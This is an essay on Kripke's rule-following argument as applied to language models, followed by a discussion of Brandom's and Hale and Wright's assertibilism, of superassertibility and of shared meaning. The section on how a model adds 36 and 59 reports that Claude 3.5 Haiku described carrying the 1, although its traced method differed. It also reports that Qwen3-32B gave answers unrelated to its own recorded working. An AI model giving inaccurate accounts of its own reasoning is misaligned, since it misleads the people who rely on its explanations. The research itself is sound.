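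The philosopher John McDowell rejects an assumption behind the sceptic's regress, that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Shortly after stating the paradox from which Kripke starts, Wittgenstein wrote that one can grasp a rule in a way that isn't an interpretation, and that this grasp shows in obeying the rule or going against it. The second driver had to interpret the sign because mud covered the date. If the sign had been clean, he would have read it and driven on without choosing between possible readings, because he grew up among people who use road signs.

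If McDowell is right, the regress never begins. But he explains what grasping a rule consists in only in terms that already include rules and correctness, and he thinks nobody should expect more. Kripke considered the related proposal that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state which nothing else explains. He allowed that this might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because a finite mind would somehow have to hold directions for endlessly many cases. McDowell's view also helps little when we doubt whether a machine grasps a rule, because the only test it offers is watching how the machine takes part in the practice.

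### Sums longer than any in training

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. They treat a model's training text as a finite history of use. They argue that a high test score cannot by itself establish that the model has acquired a rule, because a test adds only finitely many cases.

They then looked for cases where models diverge from addition. They trained several small, publicly available models on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Some versions of the training provided extra help. One added information about each number's size and digits to the model's input and rewarded internal states that reflected it. Another labelled each digit with its column. The table shows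 how often three of the models gave the right answer.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Extra help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | number information | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | number information | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
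| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | number information | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Kripke's sceptic had to imagine someone whose answers depart from addition just past the familiar cases. The Llama model without extra help comes close to this, since it adds numbers of up to 15 digits quite well but almost never succeeds with 16 or 17 digits. The three Qwen rows also show how a finite set of examples can be continued in different ways. All three versions learned from sums of the same lengths, but how they handled longer numbers depended on how the engineers had presented the digits.

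It is less clear that these models failed to learn the *procedure* for adding. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a longer sum tests both keeping track of a longer numeral and adding its columns. The column labels contain nothing about carrying, yet they raised the Qwen model's score on the longest sums from zero to about a third. So at least part of the trouble was lining up the digits.

### Forming a rule and applying it

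Larger models took tests that supplied a rule or asked for one. In one test, for example, a problem says that Janet collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at \$2 each. The model must write a formula for her daily earnings, $(a-b-c)d$. It then receives its own formula with figures from a new story, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at \$17 each. The correct result is \$3,485. The test had 214 such pairs.

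Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the new problems almost equally well when asked directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but Qwen3-32B did better through its own formulas (86.9% compared with 72.0%). When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, the scores through the formulas fell to 43.5% for Qwen3-32B and 30.4% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote a correct formula more than 85% of the time.

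Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned to use abstraction. The scores with huge figures support this only weakly, because a person without a calculator might also write $(a-b-c)d$ and then get the multiplication wrong. Qwen3-32B scored only slightly better, at 45.3%, when it worked directly from the same labelled figures without a formula of its own, which also suggests that arithmetic was the main obstacle. The gap with ordinary figures is stronger evidence, especially for the 8B model.

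In a simpler test with 190 addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B got 90.0% of the numerical answers right but only 64.7% of the formulas. However, the scorers accepted only one way of writing each formula. Also, after seeing five worked examples, some of the smallest models did better on the formulas than on the numbers.

The most revealing test gave the models a written procedure for addition. At each step they had to add the last two digits and any carry, put the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, drop the digits they had used and repeat. They also had to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums, but only 28 of its 594 correct answers across all lengths matched the result of its recorded steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step, which led to 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. That answer agreed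 with the rule for addition even though the model hadn't followed the written procedure.

Results on geometry problems were similar. Barman and colleagues stated a criterion, such as the equation for points on a sphere, and asked yes-or-no questions that required the model to apply it. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% of its responses combined a correct answer with sound working. For Llama-3.1-70B, the corresponding figures were 80.0% and 69.0%.

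We can infer little from these results about the strongest current models. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the tests included none of the leading commercial systems. Barman and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, in which a model generates lengthy working before it answers. One of their results suggests how much working can matter. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of single calculations right, but it scored 27.5% when it had to combine up to five of them and give only the final number. When the steps were numbered and it was asked for each intermediate result, it scored 97.2%.

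More working didn't always help, however. On 35-digit sums, Qwen3-32B scored 26% when asked for only the answer and 14% when asked to calculate step by step in its own way. Barman and colleagues accept that training on intermediate steps or giving a model tools may extend the range further. A model that can run a short program can use it for long sums, as people do. We would need a separate test to find out whether the strongest models lose accuracy on long sums without such help, because their scores on other kinds of mathematics can't settle it.

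### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They replaced parts of the model with a stand-in whose components are easier to interpret, and followed which components influenced which others.

The researchers found that the model uses two main routes in parallel. One works with rough sizes and produces a sum near 92. The other uses only the final digits, and a component that responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5. The model combines the two results and outputs 95. The final-digit component also became active in settings other than sums written with a plus sign, including one where the model had to predict the year of a journal article from its volume number.

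When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace did not show this method. According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations written by people, who carry the 1, but no descriptions of what a network does internally.

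The trace covers small sums in one model, and the stand-in only approximates the network. Even so, the trace undermines any argument that relies on a model's account of its own method. If a chatbot explains that it carried the 1, this shows that it can produce a good *justification* for 95. Likewise, someone who knows by heart that 6 × 7 is 42 may explain the answer by adding six sevens, although she didn't add them to get it.

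The unusual method also doesn't show that the model isn't adding. Plus and quus are functions, which pair numbers with answers but don't specify how to find those answers. A person who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and then subtracting 1 is still adding, just like someone who carries. The two routes could be a perfectly good way to add two-digit numbers, but it's unclear how far they extend, and a route that finds the final digit isn't enough for long sums. Barman and colleagues found that training a small Llama model with number information made the last digit of the sum much easier to read from the model's internal states, but its accuracy still collapsed when the numbers got longer.

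### Do models only match patterns?

A language model has seen only a finite number of examples, and these fit many rules. People sometimes conclude that it matches patterns without following any rule, but the same reasoning applies to every schoolchild. The sums a child was taught are also finite in number, and they fit quus as well as plus. If the argument shows that models mean nothing by "plus", it shows that the child means nothing by it either. Anyone who thinks she does mean addition has to find a fault in the argument or adopt one of the replies to it, and must then ask whether the same reply works for a model.

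Barman and colleagues distinguish the two cases because other people correct a speaker as part of a continuing practice, whereas a model taking a test is judged only against a fixed record of past judgments. This difference in how they are held to the rule matters if communal correction is the best reply to the sceptic. It would matter less if the rewards and penalties of post-training also count as correction, which is a separate question. Either way, the speaker and the model both have a finite number of examples, so that does not distinguish them.

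Errors on long sums don't settle the question either. People also forget to carry, and the Encyclopedia points out that such lapses cast no doubt on what they mean. A wrong total counts as the woman's mistake because she means plus. But the pattern of errors can still help show whether they are occasional slips. Suppose someone knows how to add and has the same small chance of a slip in every column. If she gets 90% of five-digit sums right, she should get about $0.9^7$, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B's 39% is not far below that. Llama-3.1-70B scored 82% on the shorter sums, so by the same reasoning it should have scored about 25% on the longer ones, but it got none right. The small Llama model that learned sums of up to 15 digits scored 0.1% on the next two lengths, where occasional slips would predict around 90%, so carelessness can't explain its errors.

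A person who notices that her working leads to 100,000 but her answer is 96,460 will usually go back, because she takes both to be results of the same sum. Qwen3-32B also differed from a person here, since its responses gave both figures without reconciling them. This is good evidence that the supplied procedure wasn't guiding its answer, but it covers only one model under particular conditions, and other models may behave differently. Kripke's argument is too general to provide such evidence about any model.

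The argument does show that no test score can prove that a model has a rule, because every finite set of right answers also fits some quus-like alternative. This applies both to the tests Barman and colleagues propose and to the ones they criticize, even if a much stronger model gets a perfect score. A schoolteacher's lifetime of correct sums doesn't rule out every such alternative either. We still credit her with addition because she extends it to new cases, corrects herself and can say what would count as a mistake, and it would be odd to demand more of a machine.

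Language models raise a special difficulty about what makes an output a mistake. Kripke discussed calculators, which can also jam or run out of digits. He thought such an output counts as a malfunction because the designer meant the machine to add. But nobody designed a language model's routes for adding 36 and 59. Training produced them, and engineers discovered them afterwards. When Barman and colleagues mark a 16-digit answer wrong, they apply the rule for "+" that English speakers and mathematicians already share. Whether that rule also governs the model's "+" depends on whether the model's sign has the same meaning as theirs, and the model's record of right and wrong answers isn't enough to settle that.

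## How could rules of use give a claim a content that is not about the speaker?

If a record of past answers fits too many rules to settle what a sign means, a theorist can start from the rules instead. She describes when a speaker may assert a sentence, much as a chess manual describes when a player may castle, and tries to explain the sentence's meaning by those rules. Philosophers call this approach assertibilism. Michael Dummett's work drew philosophers' attention to it in the 1960s, and Robert Brandom has since developed it in detail.

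Explaining content by rules of use is appealing partly because rules for making moves in a game are fairly easy to understand. But a person's evidence is usually what permits them to assert something. The driver who misread the muddy sign had good evidence, so the rules allowed him to say that the bridge was closed, even though it was open. How could rules about what he may say make his sentence about the bridge and not about his own evidence?

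### Two sentences, one set of conditions

Brandom, in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* (2000), makes the difficulty precise with a pair of sentences about a colour sample:

- "The swatch is red."
- "I may now properly assert that the swatch is red."

Whenever a speaker may properly assert "The swatch is red", she may also properly assert "I can properly assert that the swatch is red", since the second sentence only states what she takes for granted in asserting the first. If the conditions for proper assertion fix meaning, the two sentences mean the same. But only the second is about the speaker, and one can be true while the other is false. If the swatch is red but locked in a drawer, where nobody is in a position to say what color it is, only the first is true. If the swatch is white but lit by a red lamp, she may properly call it red even though it isn't, so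 only the second is true.

There are many such pairs. "I will write a book about Hegel" is paired with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". In *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content* (2010), Bob Hale and Crispin Wright add "All ravens are black", which is paired with a report that we have good evidence for the claim and no significant evidence against it.

The members of a pair behave differently inside longer sentences. To assert "The swatch is not red", a speaker needs evidence that it is some other colour. To assert "I may not properly assert that the swatch is red", she only has to lack evidence about its colour. This difference doesn't solve the assertibilist's problem, because she can't explain it. The meaning of a negated sentence should depend on the meaning of the sentence it negates, and she has given both members of the pair the same meaning.

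### Splitting propriety in two

To solve this, Brandom replaces the single idea of a proper assertion with the ideas of *commitment* and *entitlement*. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment, which brings further commitments with it. Anyone who says that the swatch is red ought also to accept that it is coloured, whether or not she has thought about it. Whether she is entitled to her commitment depends on whether she has adequate reasons for it. People can ask for those reasons, and she gives them by making other claims that support the first.

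Each participant keeps score of what the others are committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane 2009) gives the example of Jill, who is keeping score on Tom. When Tom says that boysenberries are red, Jill adds that to her list of his commitments, along with "boysenberries are coloured". If she thinks he is entitled to the claim about red, she puts a star beside it. She also takes that claim to support "boysenberries are edible", so she stars that too, unless something else on the list counts against it. But if Tom has also said that boysenberries are blue, she stars neither that claim nor the one about red.

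Jill withholds the stars because she treats "red" and "blue" as incompatible. Brandom defines this relation using the two ideas he already has:

$$p \text{ is incompatible with } q \text{ if commitment to } p \text{ rules out entitlement to } q$$

Incompatibility then yields a kind of entailment. "The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because everything incompatible with the swatch being red is also incompatible with it being vermilion.

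Brandom can now compare the two swatch sentences by what each is incompatible with. "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with "I may now properly assert that the swatch is red", because there would be nobody to have the permission, but it is compatible with "The swatch is red". Suppose a speaker says that no swatch is present but her optic nerve is receiving the same stimulation a red one would cause. Her claim is incompatible with "The swatch is red", but compatible with her having had every right to say so. The two swatch sentences therefore differ in content, because each is incompatible with something that is compatible with the other.

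The result doesn't depend on the vague phrase "properly assert". Suppose the longer sentence is instead "I am committed to the claim that the swatch is red". A speaker can become entitled to that by remembering that she has just said the swatch is red, but she has to look at the swatch to become entitled to "The swatch is red". If the longer sentence is "I am entitled to the claim that the swatch is red", the two still differ, because she would be rash to accept that the swatch is red whenever she is entitled to claim it is. The sentences in the Hegel pair differ too. Brandom points out that many books called "Volume I" have no second volume, so people can foresee writing books they never write. Likewise, "I will die in the next ten minutes" is incompatible with writing the book but not with foreseeing it.

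Brandom had already argued along these lines in *Making It Explicit*. According to Reinikainen, in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*, he wanted to block two inferences. A person who inferred "I claim that *p*" from *p*, for every *p*, would take herself to know everything, and if she inferred *p* from "I claim that *p*", she would take herself to be infallible. Brandom accepts that both inferences preserve commitment, but denies that they preserve entitlement. He then shows that *p* and "I claim that *p*" are incompatible with different claims.

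Brandom does not use the notion of truth in this argument. If the argument succeeds, people who only keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements can still make claims that are not about those commitments or entitlements.

### Truth and objectivity

Hale and Wright think that Brandom conflates two questions. Their *Truth question* is how claims governed by rules of warrant can also be subject to a norm of truth, so that a claim can be warranted without being true, or true without being warranted. Their *Objectivity question* is how such rules can produce claims that are not about the speaker's attitudes or permissions.

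The Truth question arises even for claims about evidence. An ornithologist may have good reason to say that nobody has found significant evidence against the claim that all ravens are black, even though a colleague filed a well-documented sighting of a non-black raven that morning. Her statement is warranted but false. It still isn't objective in Brandom's sense, because it is about the evidence she and her colleagues have.

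Still, an answer to either question helps with the other. Suppose Brandom has shown that *p* differs in content from "it is assertible that *p*", which Hale and Wright write as $A(p)$. They add a truth operator that obeys the usual schema:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(p) \leftrightarrow p$$

They reason that if *p* and $A(p)$ differ in content, either could be assertible without the other, and so truth and assertibility would differ. Suppose $A(p)$ holds but $A(A(p))$ doesn't. Putting $A(p)$ into the schema gives $\mathrm{Tr}(A(p))$, so the claim that *p* is assertible is true but not assertible. Now suppose $A(A(p))$ holds but $A(p)$ doesn't. Then the schema gives $\neg\mathrm{Tr}(A(p))$, so that claim is assertible but not true.

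These suppositions sit awkwardly with the swatch example, where a speaker may assert both sentences or neither. The driver with the muddy sign offers an easier route to the same conclusion. For him it was assertible that the bridge was closed, and it was not closed:

$$A(p) \land \neg p \;\Rightarrow\; A(p) \land \neg\mathrm{Tr}(p)$$

So far this gives only two operators that can diverge. Price's Mo'ans had a word that satisfied the schema, but they still lacked a norm of truth. Hale and Wright accept that a further argument must show that speakers ought to aim at what the new operator picks out, and they rely on Wright's 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity* for that argument.

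### Claims that share their entitlements

Their main criticism is that the definition of incompatibility requires a commitment to rule out an entitlement, and it is not obvious how one ever could. Suppose a man believes, on no evidence, that the county closes every bridge in October. In October he is committed to a particular bridge being closed, but he can see lorries crossing it, so he has excellent grounds for saying that it is open. His commitment does not take away those grounds. Brandom can't reply that only well-founded commitments count, because that would undo his distinction between commitment and entitlement.

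So ruling out has to work like a penalty in a game, in which the rules make anyone with a certain commitment forfeit a certain entitlement. Jill applies such a rule when she withholds Tom's stars. At this stage Brandom can't use the meaning of the sentences to explain the rule, since that meaning is what he wants to explain.

Hale and Wright argue that rules of this kind can't separate the swatch sentences correctly. Let $R$ be "The swatch is red", let $M$ be "I may now properly assert that the swatch is red", and let $N$ be "No one knows anything about the colour of the swatch". $N$ is incompatible with $M$ but compatible with $R$. Write $C$ for commitment and $E$ for entitlement. Then:

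$$
\begin{aligned}
&C(N) \rightarrow \neg E(M) &&\text{because } N \text{ and } M \text{ are incompatible}\\
&E(R) \leftrightarrow E(M) &&\text{because } R \text{ and } M \text{ are proper in the same circumstances}\\
&C(N) \rightarrow \neg E(R) &&\text{from the two lines above}
\end{aligned}
$$

By Brandom's definition, the last line also makes $N$ incompatible with $R$. But the swatch can be red when no one knows anything about its colour.

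Brandom suggested that the second line might fail. If reliable eyesight is enough for entitlement, a woman could be entitled to "The swatch is red" without good reason to think she is. Hale and Wright answer that reliability could also entitle her, without her knowing it, to the claim that she is entitled. They add that if she can have one entitlement without the other, the two claims were never proper in the same circumstances, so the assertibilist had no problem to solve.

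We could also start the test with commitment to $R$ or to $M$. Hale and Wright say that this can't matter, since incompatibility is symmetric, but symmetry may not be enough to show that. On Reinikainen's account of *Making It Explicit*, two claims are incompatible when commitment to each rules out entitlement to the other. Incompatibility is then symmetric even if commitment to one claim sometimes rules out entitlement to another but not the reverse. The rules could let someone who calls the swatch red on a hunch keep her entitlement to "No one knows anything about the colour of the swatch". $R$ and $N$ would then be compatible after all.

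### The grey raven

The raven example works from that other end, and it makes this way out look less promising. A birdwatcher might accept either of two claims:

- The generalization: all ravens are black.
- The evidence report: we have good evidence that all ravens are black, and no significant evidence against it.

Now she receives a clear photograph that entitles her to say, "A grey raven is nesting in the Cairngorm Mountains." That statement is incompatible with the generalization but compatible with the evidence report, since there could be a grey raven that nobody had come across. A good account of incompatibility should therefore distinguish the generalization from the report.

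Hale and Wright let Brandom use a richer notion of ruling out than his game strictly allows. On this notion, a commitment rules out an entitlement if nobody could rationally and clear-headedly accept both. A birdwatcher committed to the generalization can't accept the entitlement that the photograph gives her. She can't accept that entitlement if she is committed to the evidence report either, because she is then denying exactly the kind of counter-evidence that the photograph provides. The earlier proof showed the converse, that commitment to the sighting removes entitlement to the evidence report. So the sighting is incompatible with both claims, even on the two-way definition.

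The generalization conflicts with the bird itself, while the evidence report conflicts with our *having evidence* of the bird. Brandom needs to count only conflicts of the first kind, which come from the contents of the claims. But if he can already pick out those conflicts, there is nothing left for him to explain in terms of commitment and entitlement.

### Brandom's distinction between two entitlements

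Two footnotes in Brandom's chapter suggest an answer. In his account, a scorekeeper first works out which claims a speaker is entitled to at first sight, then strikes out any that are incompatible with the speaker's other commitments. The speaker has final entitlement to the claims that remain. Wright pointed out to him that two claims with different incompatibilities can't agree in final entitlement. Brandom accepts this, and proposes that when earlier assertibilists treated such pairs as proper in the same circumstances, they were in effect talking about entitlement at first sight.

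This blocks the proof. Someone who says that no one knows anything about the swatch's colour loses her final entitlement to $M$ but may keep her final entitlement to $R$, so the second line is false of final entitlement. However, the scorekeeper works out final entitlements by striking out incompatible claims, so she must already know which claims are incompatible. If incompatibility is then defined in terms of final entitlement, the explanation is circular.

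Brandom could reply that the striking out comes first. Players would learn to withhold the star in some combinations and not in others, and "incompatible" would be the theorist's name for what they do. He also says that if some ways of understanding commitment and entitlement fail to draw the distinctions he wants, that is a reason to use others. This seems enough to show that a game *could* have rules that treat the swatch sentences differently, but it doesn't show how players pick up those rules without first grasping that one sentence is about a swatch and the other about a speaker. Critics have also found the basic notions unclear. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that, contrary to Brandom's claim, commitment and entitlement can't be analogous to obligation and permission.

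### A warrant that survives

Hale and Wright suggest that the assertibilist should begin with the Truth question. An old proposal equates truth with what people could properly assert in ideal conditions, such as having all the evidence. Brandom calls this proposal hopeless, and Hale and Wright largely agree. It is usually unclear what the ideal conditions would be. The proposal also fails for a claim such as "Nobody is ever in ideal conditions". Nobody in ideal conditions could properly assert this, so under the proposal it could never count as true.

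Their alternative, which Wright had developed in earlier work, appeals only to ordinary conditions that keep improving. A claim is *superassertible* if somebody has or could get a warrant for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. This is close to Peirce's view of true belief.

The driver's claim on Tuesday was warranted but not superassertible, because wiping the mud off the sign or going down to the river would have destroyed the warrant. Suppose instead that a flood closes the bridge at three in the morning, when everybody is asleep. Anyone who went to look would get a warrant for saying that it is closed, and suppose that nothing learned later would overturn that warrant. "The bridge is closed" is then superassertible, although nobody yet has a warrant for asserting it. If truth is superassertibility, the two norms can diverge in both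 directions, which answers the Truth question.

The claim that the driver could properly assert on Tuesday morning, with the evidence he had, that the bridge was closed is superassertible. Cleaning the sign, going to the river and interviewing the road crew wouldn't overturn it, because he did have that evidence. The claim that the bridge was closed is not superassertible. The two claims therefore have different truth conditions and different contents, which also answers the Objectivity question. The two raven claims differ in the same way, since a sighting next year could overturn the generalization without changing what evidence we have now.

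This is simpler than Brandom's route, but it ties truth to evidence that someone could get. If nobody counted the cars that crossed the bridge on a certain day in 1950 and no trace survives, perhaps no available information would warrant any particular number, and no answer would be superassertible. Most people would still say that one answer is right. Hale and Wright refer to Wright's earlier work for the conditions under which superassertibility can play the role of truth, and this case suggests that those conditions don't hold everywhere.

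### Error and ignorance

Brandom has his own doubts about what counts as an improvement in someone's information, which he presents as suspicions rather than a finished argument. Hale and Wright quote them from his unpublished notes of 1997.

The first driver, standing at a real barrier on Monday, might learn many new things that day but also pick up the false belief that a film crew has put fake barriers on the local roads. He would then lose his warrant for saying that the bridge is closed. If improvements may include false beliefs, any warrant could probably be upset by some false belief, and nothing will be superassertible. If they may not, the theorist seems to have used truth to explain superassertibility, and so can't use superassertibility to explain truth. Brandom thinks that missing information causes the same trouble, and that it is even harder to avoid.

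Hale and Wright have three replies about error. They doubt that the circle would matter, because the Truth question asks how there can be two norms, not for an analysis of truth. We can see the difference between telling the second driver that he had no right to speak and telling him that a clean sign shows he was wrong, even if we need the word "true" to say what makes information better.

They also propose that new beliefs may be false but must at least be warranted. As people learn more, it should become harder for them to have good reasons for false beliefs. The Monday driver, for example, can ask the film crew. Hale and Wright say only that it is rather implausible that *every* warrant would eventually be defeated by some well-supported false belief. That is a reasonable presumption, but they don't prove it.

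Their third reply defines improvement without using the word "true". Let $I$ and $J$ be sets of beliefs. Then $J$ improves on $I$ if and only if

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\exists p\,(p \in J \land p \notin I \land p)\\
\land\;\; &\neg\exists p\,(p \in J \land p \notin I \land \neg p)\\
\land\;\; &\forall p\,((p \in I \land p) \rightarrow p \in J)
\end{aligned}
$$

If the bridge is closed, for example, the top line requires the driver to gain the belief that it is closed. If the barriers are real, the middle line forbids him to gain the belief that they are fake. The bottom line forbids him to lose a belief that was right. A fuller version also counts dropping a false belief as a gain.

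These formulas contain no truth predicate, but they sort beliefs by whether the bridge is closed and the barriers are real. They presuppose sentences that are already about bridges and barriers. Hale and Wright complained that Brandom had to rely on content to explain content. An assertibilist who hoped to build content from permitted moves alone could make nearly the same complaint about this definition.

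They have a better answer on ignorance, which is that a claim can be superassertible without anyone being sure that it is. Nobody ever knows that they have learned everything relevant, so anyone who calls a claim superassertible may have to take it back. But the warrant of the driver at the barrier may in fact survive everything anyone could find out, even though he can never be sure that it will.

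### What makes the right answer right?

Even if Brandom's argument succeeds, Reinikainen points out that its result is negative. It shows that being correct is not the same as being taken to be correct by the speaker, or even by everybody, but it doesn't explain what makes a claim correct.

Reinikainen distinguishes three kinds of norm in *Making It Explicit*. With a greeting gesture, the whole community can't be wrong, because the right gesture is the one they accept. With a second kind of norm, everyone can be wrong. With the third kind, which is properly objective, the objects people talk about help determine what is correct. Brandom says he wants norms of the third kind, but his argument establishes at most that everyone can be wrong. When a whole county trusts the muddy sign, we want to say that the open bridge itself makes the county's claims wrong.

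*Brandom's solution to the objectivity problem* (2005) describes a tension between two conditions Brandom sets himself, doing justice to the objectivity of conceptual norms and treating norms as instituted by people's attitudes. Jürgen Habermas doubted that Brandom's account of objectivity ultimately succeeds, and Brandom called this scepticism understandable in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*. Shapiro argues in *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning* (2004) that Brandom never derives a sentence's truth conditions from its role in inference, but only asserts that the role settles them, relying on the theory in question.

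Reinikainen's proposed solution is conceptual realism, the view that the world, like thought, has a conceptual structure. On this view, a bridge that is open cannot also be closed, and people's rules for using "open" and "closed" can be judged against that fact. Reinikainen finds that *Making It Explicit* already relies on this idea but notes that the book gives no independent argument for it.

MacFarlane's work suggests a simpler option. Asserting is something people do, and truth is in some sense a standard of correctness for it, so a philosopher who explains meaning by use can count truth among the rules of use from the start. MacFarlane concedes that this sense of correctness is elusive, and the experiments on well-supported false claims also suggest that it is. Brandom says that such claims aren't blameworthy, because only an omniscient being could follow a rule of asserting nothing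 but truths. Still, if people do hold one another to truth as well as to evidence, a description of their practice that mentions only evidence is incomplete.

### A system trained on what may be said

Brandom uses a parrot to show what rules of use require of anyone who makes a claim. A parrot that produces the sounds of "The swatch is red" hasn't claimed anything, because it has no idea what it would be committing itself to, such as that the swatch is coloured and not green. Reliability would not change this. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms* (2022), describes another of Brandom's examples, a bird that has learned to say "It is red" whenever something red is there. That bird is in much the same position as a thermometer that registers a rise in temperature.

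A system trained on text and on people's ratings might handle consequences much better than the parrot, since people constantly write down what follows from what. But Brandom's argument requires more than inferring "coloured" from "red". The system would have to treat "The bridge is closed" differently from "I may say that the bridge is closed". Suppose it has output both, and then learns that its only road report was a forgery. It should withdraw the claim to have good grounds, but it shouldn't conclude that the bridge is open. If it learns instead that the report was genuine and came from the usual reliable office, but that the bridge had reopened an hour earlier, it should withdraw "The bridge is closed" and can maintain that it had good grounds for saying so. A system that drops both sentences in both cases, or keeps both, does not distinguish whether the bridge is closed from whether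 it may say so.

Even a system that performs perfectly here might only have learned how people reason about bridges and evidence. It would then have the right incompatibilities, but that would not settle Reinikainen's question. If the only standard for its outputs is what raters or an answer key will accept, then "closed" is correct only because of facts about what the system may say. Even when the key is out of date, nothing in the system's practice would make "closed" a mistake.

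The system can be wrong about the bridge only if some standard can overrule the key. Superassertibility suggests that the system would have to treat any approved output as provisional, seek or accept better information, and let that information show that the output was wrong when it was made. The information also has to depend on the bridge, so it could come from a camera or from a road crew who have been to look. More text written by people who copied the same key would make the system more confident without correcting its error.

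## When do two speakers say the same thing?

A road crew's report that the bridge is open can expose a mistake in an answer key only if the report contradicts the key, which means the crew must deny the same claim that the key lists as correct. Gottlob Frege argued that people can contradict each other only because such claims are not private to any one person's mind.

Frege called the content of a sentence a "thought", but he didn't mean an event in someone's mind. In his 1918 essay "The Thought", he considered what would follow if thoughts were private, as pains are. Each mathematician would have a separate Pythagorean theorem, so if one called hers true and another called his false, they wouldn't be contradicting each other. Frege compared them to two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket.

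Frege concluded that thoughts form a "third realm", separate from physical things and from the ideas in people's minds. *The Extremely Special Third Realm* explains that a Fregean thought is like an idea because nobody can perceive it with the senses, and like a stone because it doesn't need a mind to exist. Frege's conclusion goes further than the argument requires. If people can contradict each other, one person can deny what another affirms, but it doesn't follow that what they affirm and deny exists apart from all speakers.

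Two people can also use the same words without making the same claim. If a driver phones his sister and says "I'm at the bridge", she has to say "You're at the bridge" to repeat his claim, because "I" would refer to her. "Here" works similarly, and Frege noted that someone who says something on Tuesday using "today" must use "yesterday" to say the same thing on Wednesday. Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, gives less obvious examples. Whether "Everyone is present" is true depends on which group the speaker has in mind, and whether "Tipper is ready" is true depends on what Tipper is supposed to be ready for.

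Anna's "I like this coffee" and Ben's "Well, I don't" also differ in content, though both claims are judged by an impersonal standard. So claims can be judged by the same kind of standard without sharing content. Shared content, or something close to it, matters when one speaker is supposed to contradict another.

### Elms and arthritis

Two people can make the same claim even if one knows very little about its subject. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His ideas of the two trees were the same, yet his word "elm" referred to elms, and if he had called a beech an elm he would have been wrong. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which most speakers rely on the few who can tell the trees apart. Using a word with whatever meaning or reference it has in the community is called deference.

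In 1979 Tyler Burge argued that the community also helps to fix the content of people's beliefs. He described a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for example that it affects his wrists and fingers. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

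Burge then imagines the same man in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There, what he says about his thigh could be true. His bodily history and experiences are the same in both stories, but his sentence and the belief behind it have different contents. Social externalism is the view that such contents depend partly on how the speaker's community uses words.

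Donald Davidson dismissed it as "a lot of foolishness" (quoted in Briscoe 2007, *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World*). He thought people can communicate perfectly well without using words as their community does, provided their listeners work out what they mean. On his approach, the doctor might conclude that the patient uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, and that what he said about his thigh was true.

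Davidson's account fits badly with the patient's reaction. The patient accepts that he was wrong about his thigh, rather than replying that he has exactly the ailment he meant and will call it something else from now on. Another patient might well give that reply, and Davidson's account would suit him better. Deference therefore seems to depend partly on whether a speaker accepts correction, and most but not all members of a community may share its meanings.

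### If meaning depends on what people infer

Theories that explain content through inference have trouble allowing any shared meaning. Suppose the driver infers from "The bridge is closed" that nobody can walk to the shop, while his sister doesn't, because she thinks walkers can still cross a closed bridge. If every inference people are prepared to draw contributes to the meaning of their words, the driver and his sister mean different things by "closed".

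If what a speaker means depends on all of her beliefs, no two people would mean quite the same by anything, because no two people share all their beliefs. Whiting (2008) adds in *Meaning Holism and De Re Ascription* that a person's beliefs keep changing, so she wouldn't mean the same from one day to the next. If a driver said that the bridge was closed and his sister said that it wasn't, they wouldn't be contradicting each other. They would be like Frege's two people who argue over whether a banknote is genuine when each means the one in his own pocket.

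One remedy is to let only some inferences count toward a word's meaning. The step from "closed" to "not open" might belong to the meaning of "closed", while the step from "closed" to "the ferry will be crowded" reflects a belief about ferries. But W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that nobody can draw this line in a principled way. Whiting believes it can be drawn and recommends the remedy, though he leaves drawing the line for another occasion. Brandom rejects the remedy. Wanderer notes in *Communication* that the problem is particularly hard for Brandom, who openly accepts the features of inferentialism that lead to it and avoids most of the proposed solutions.

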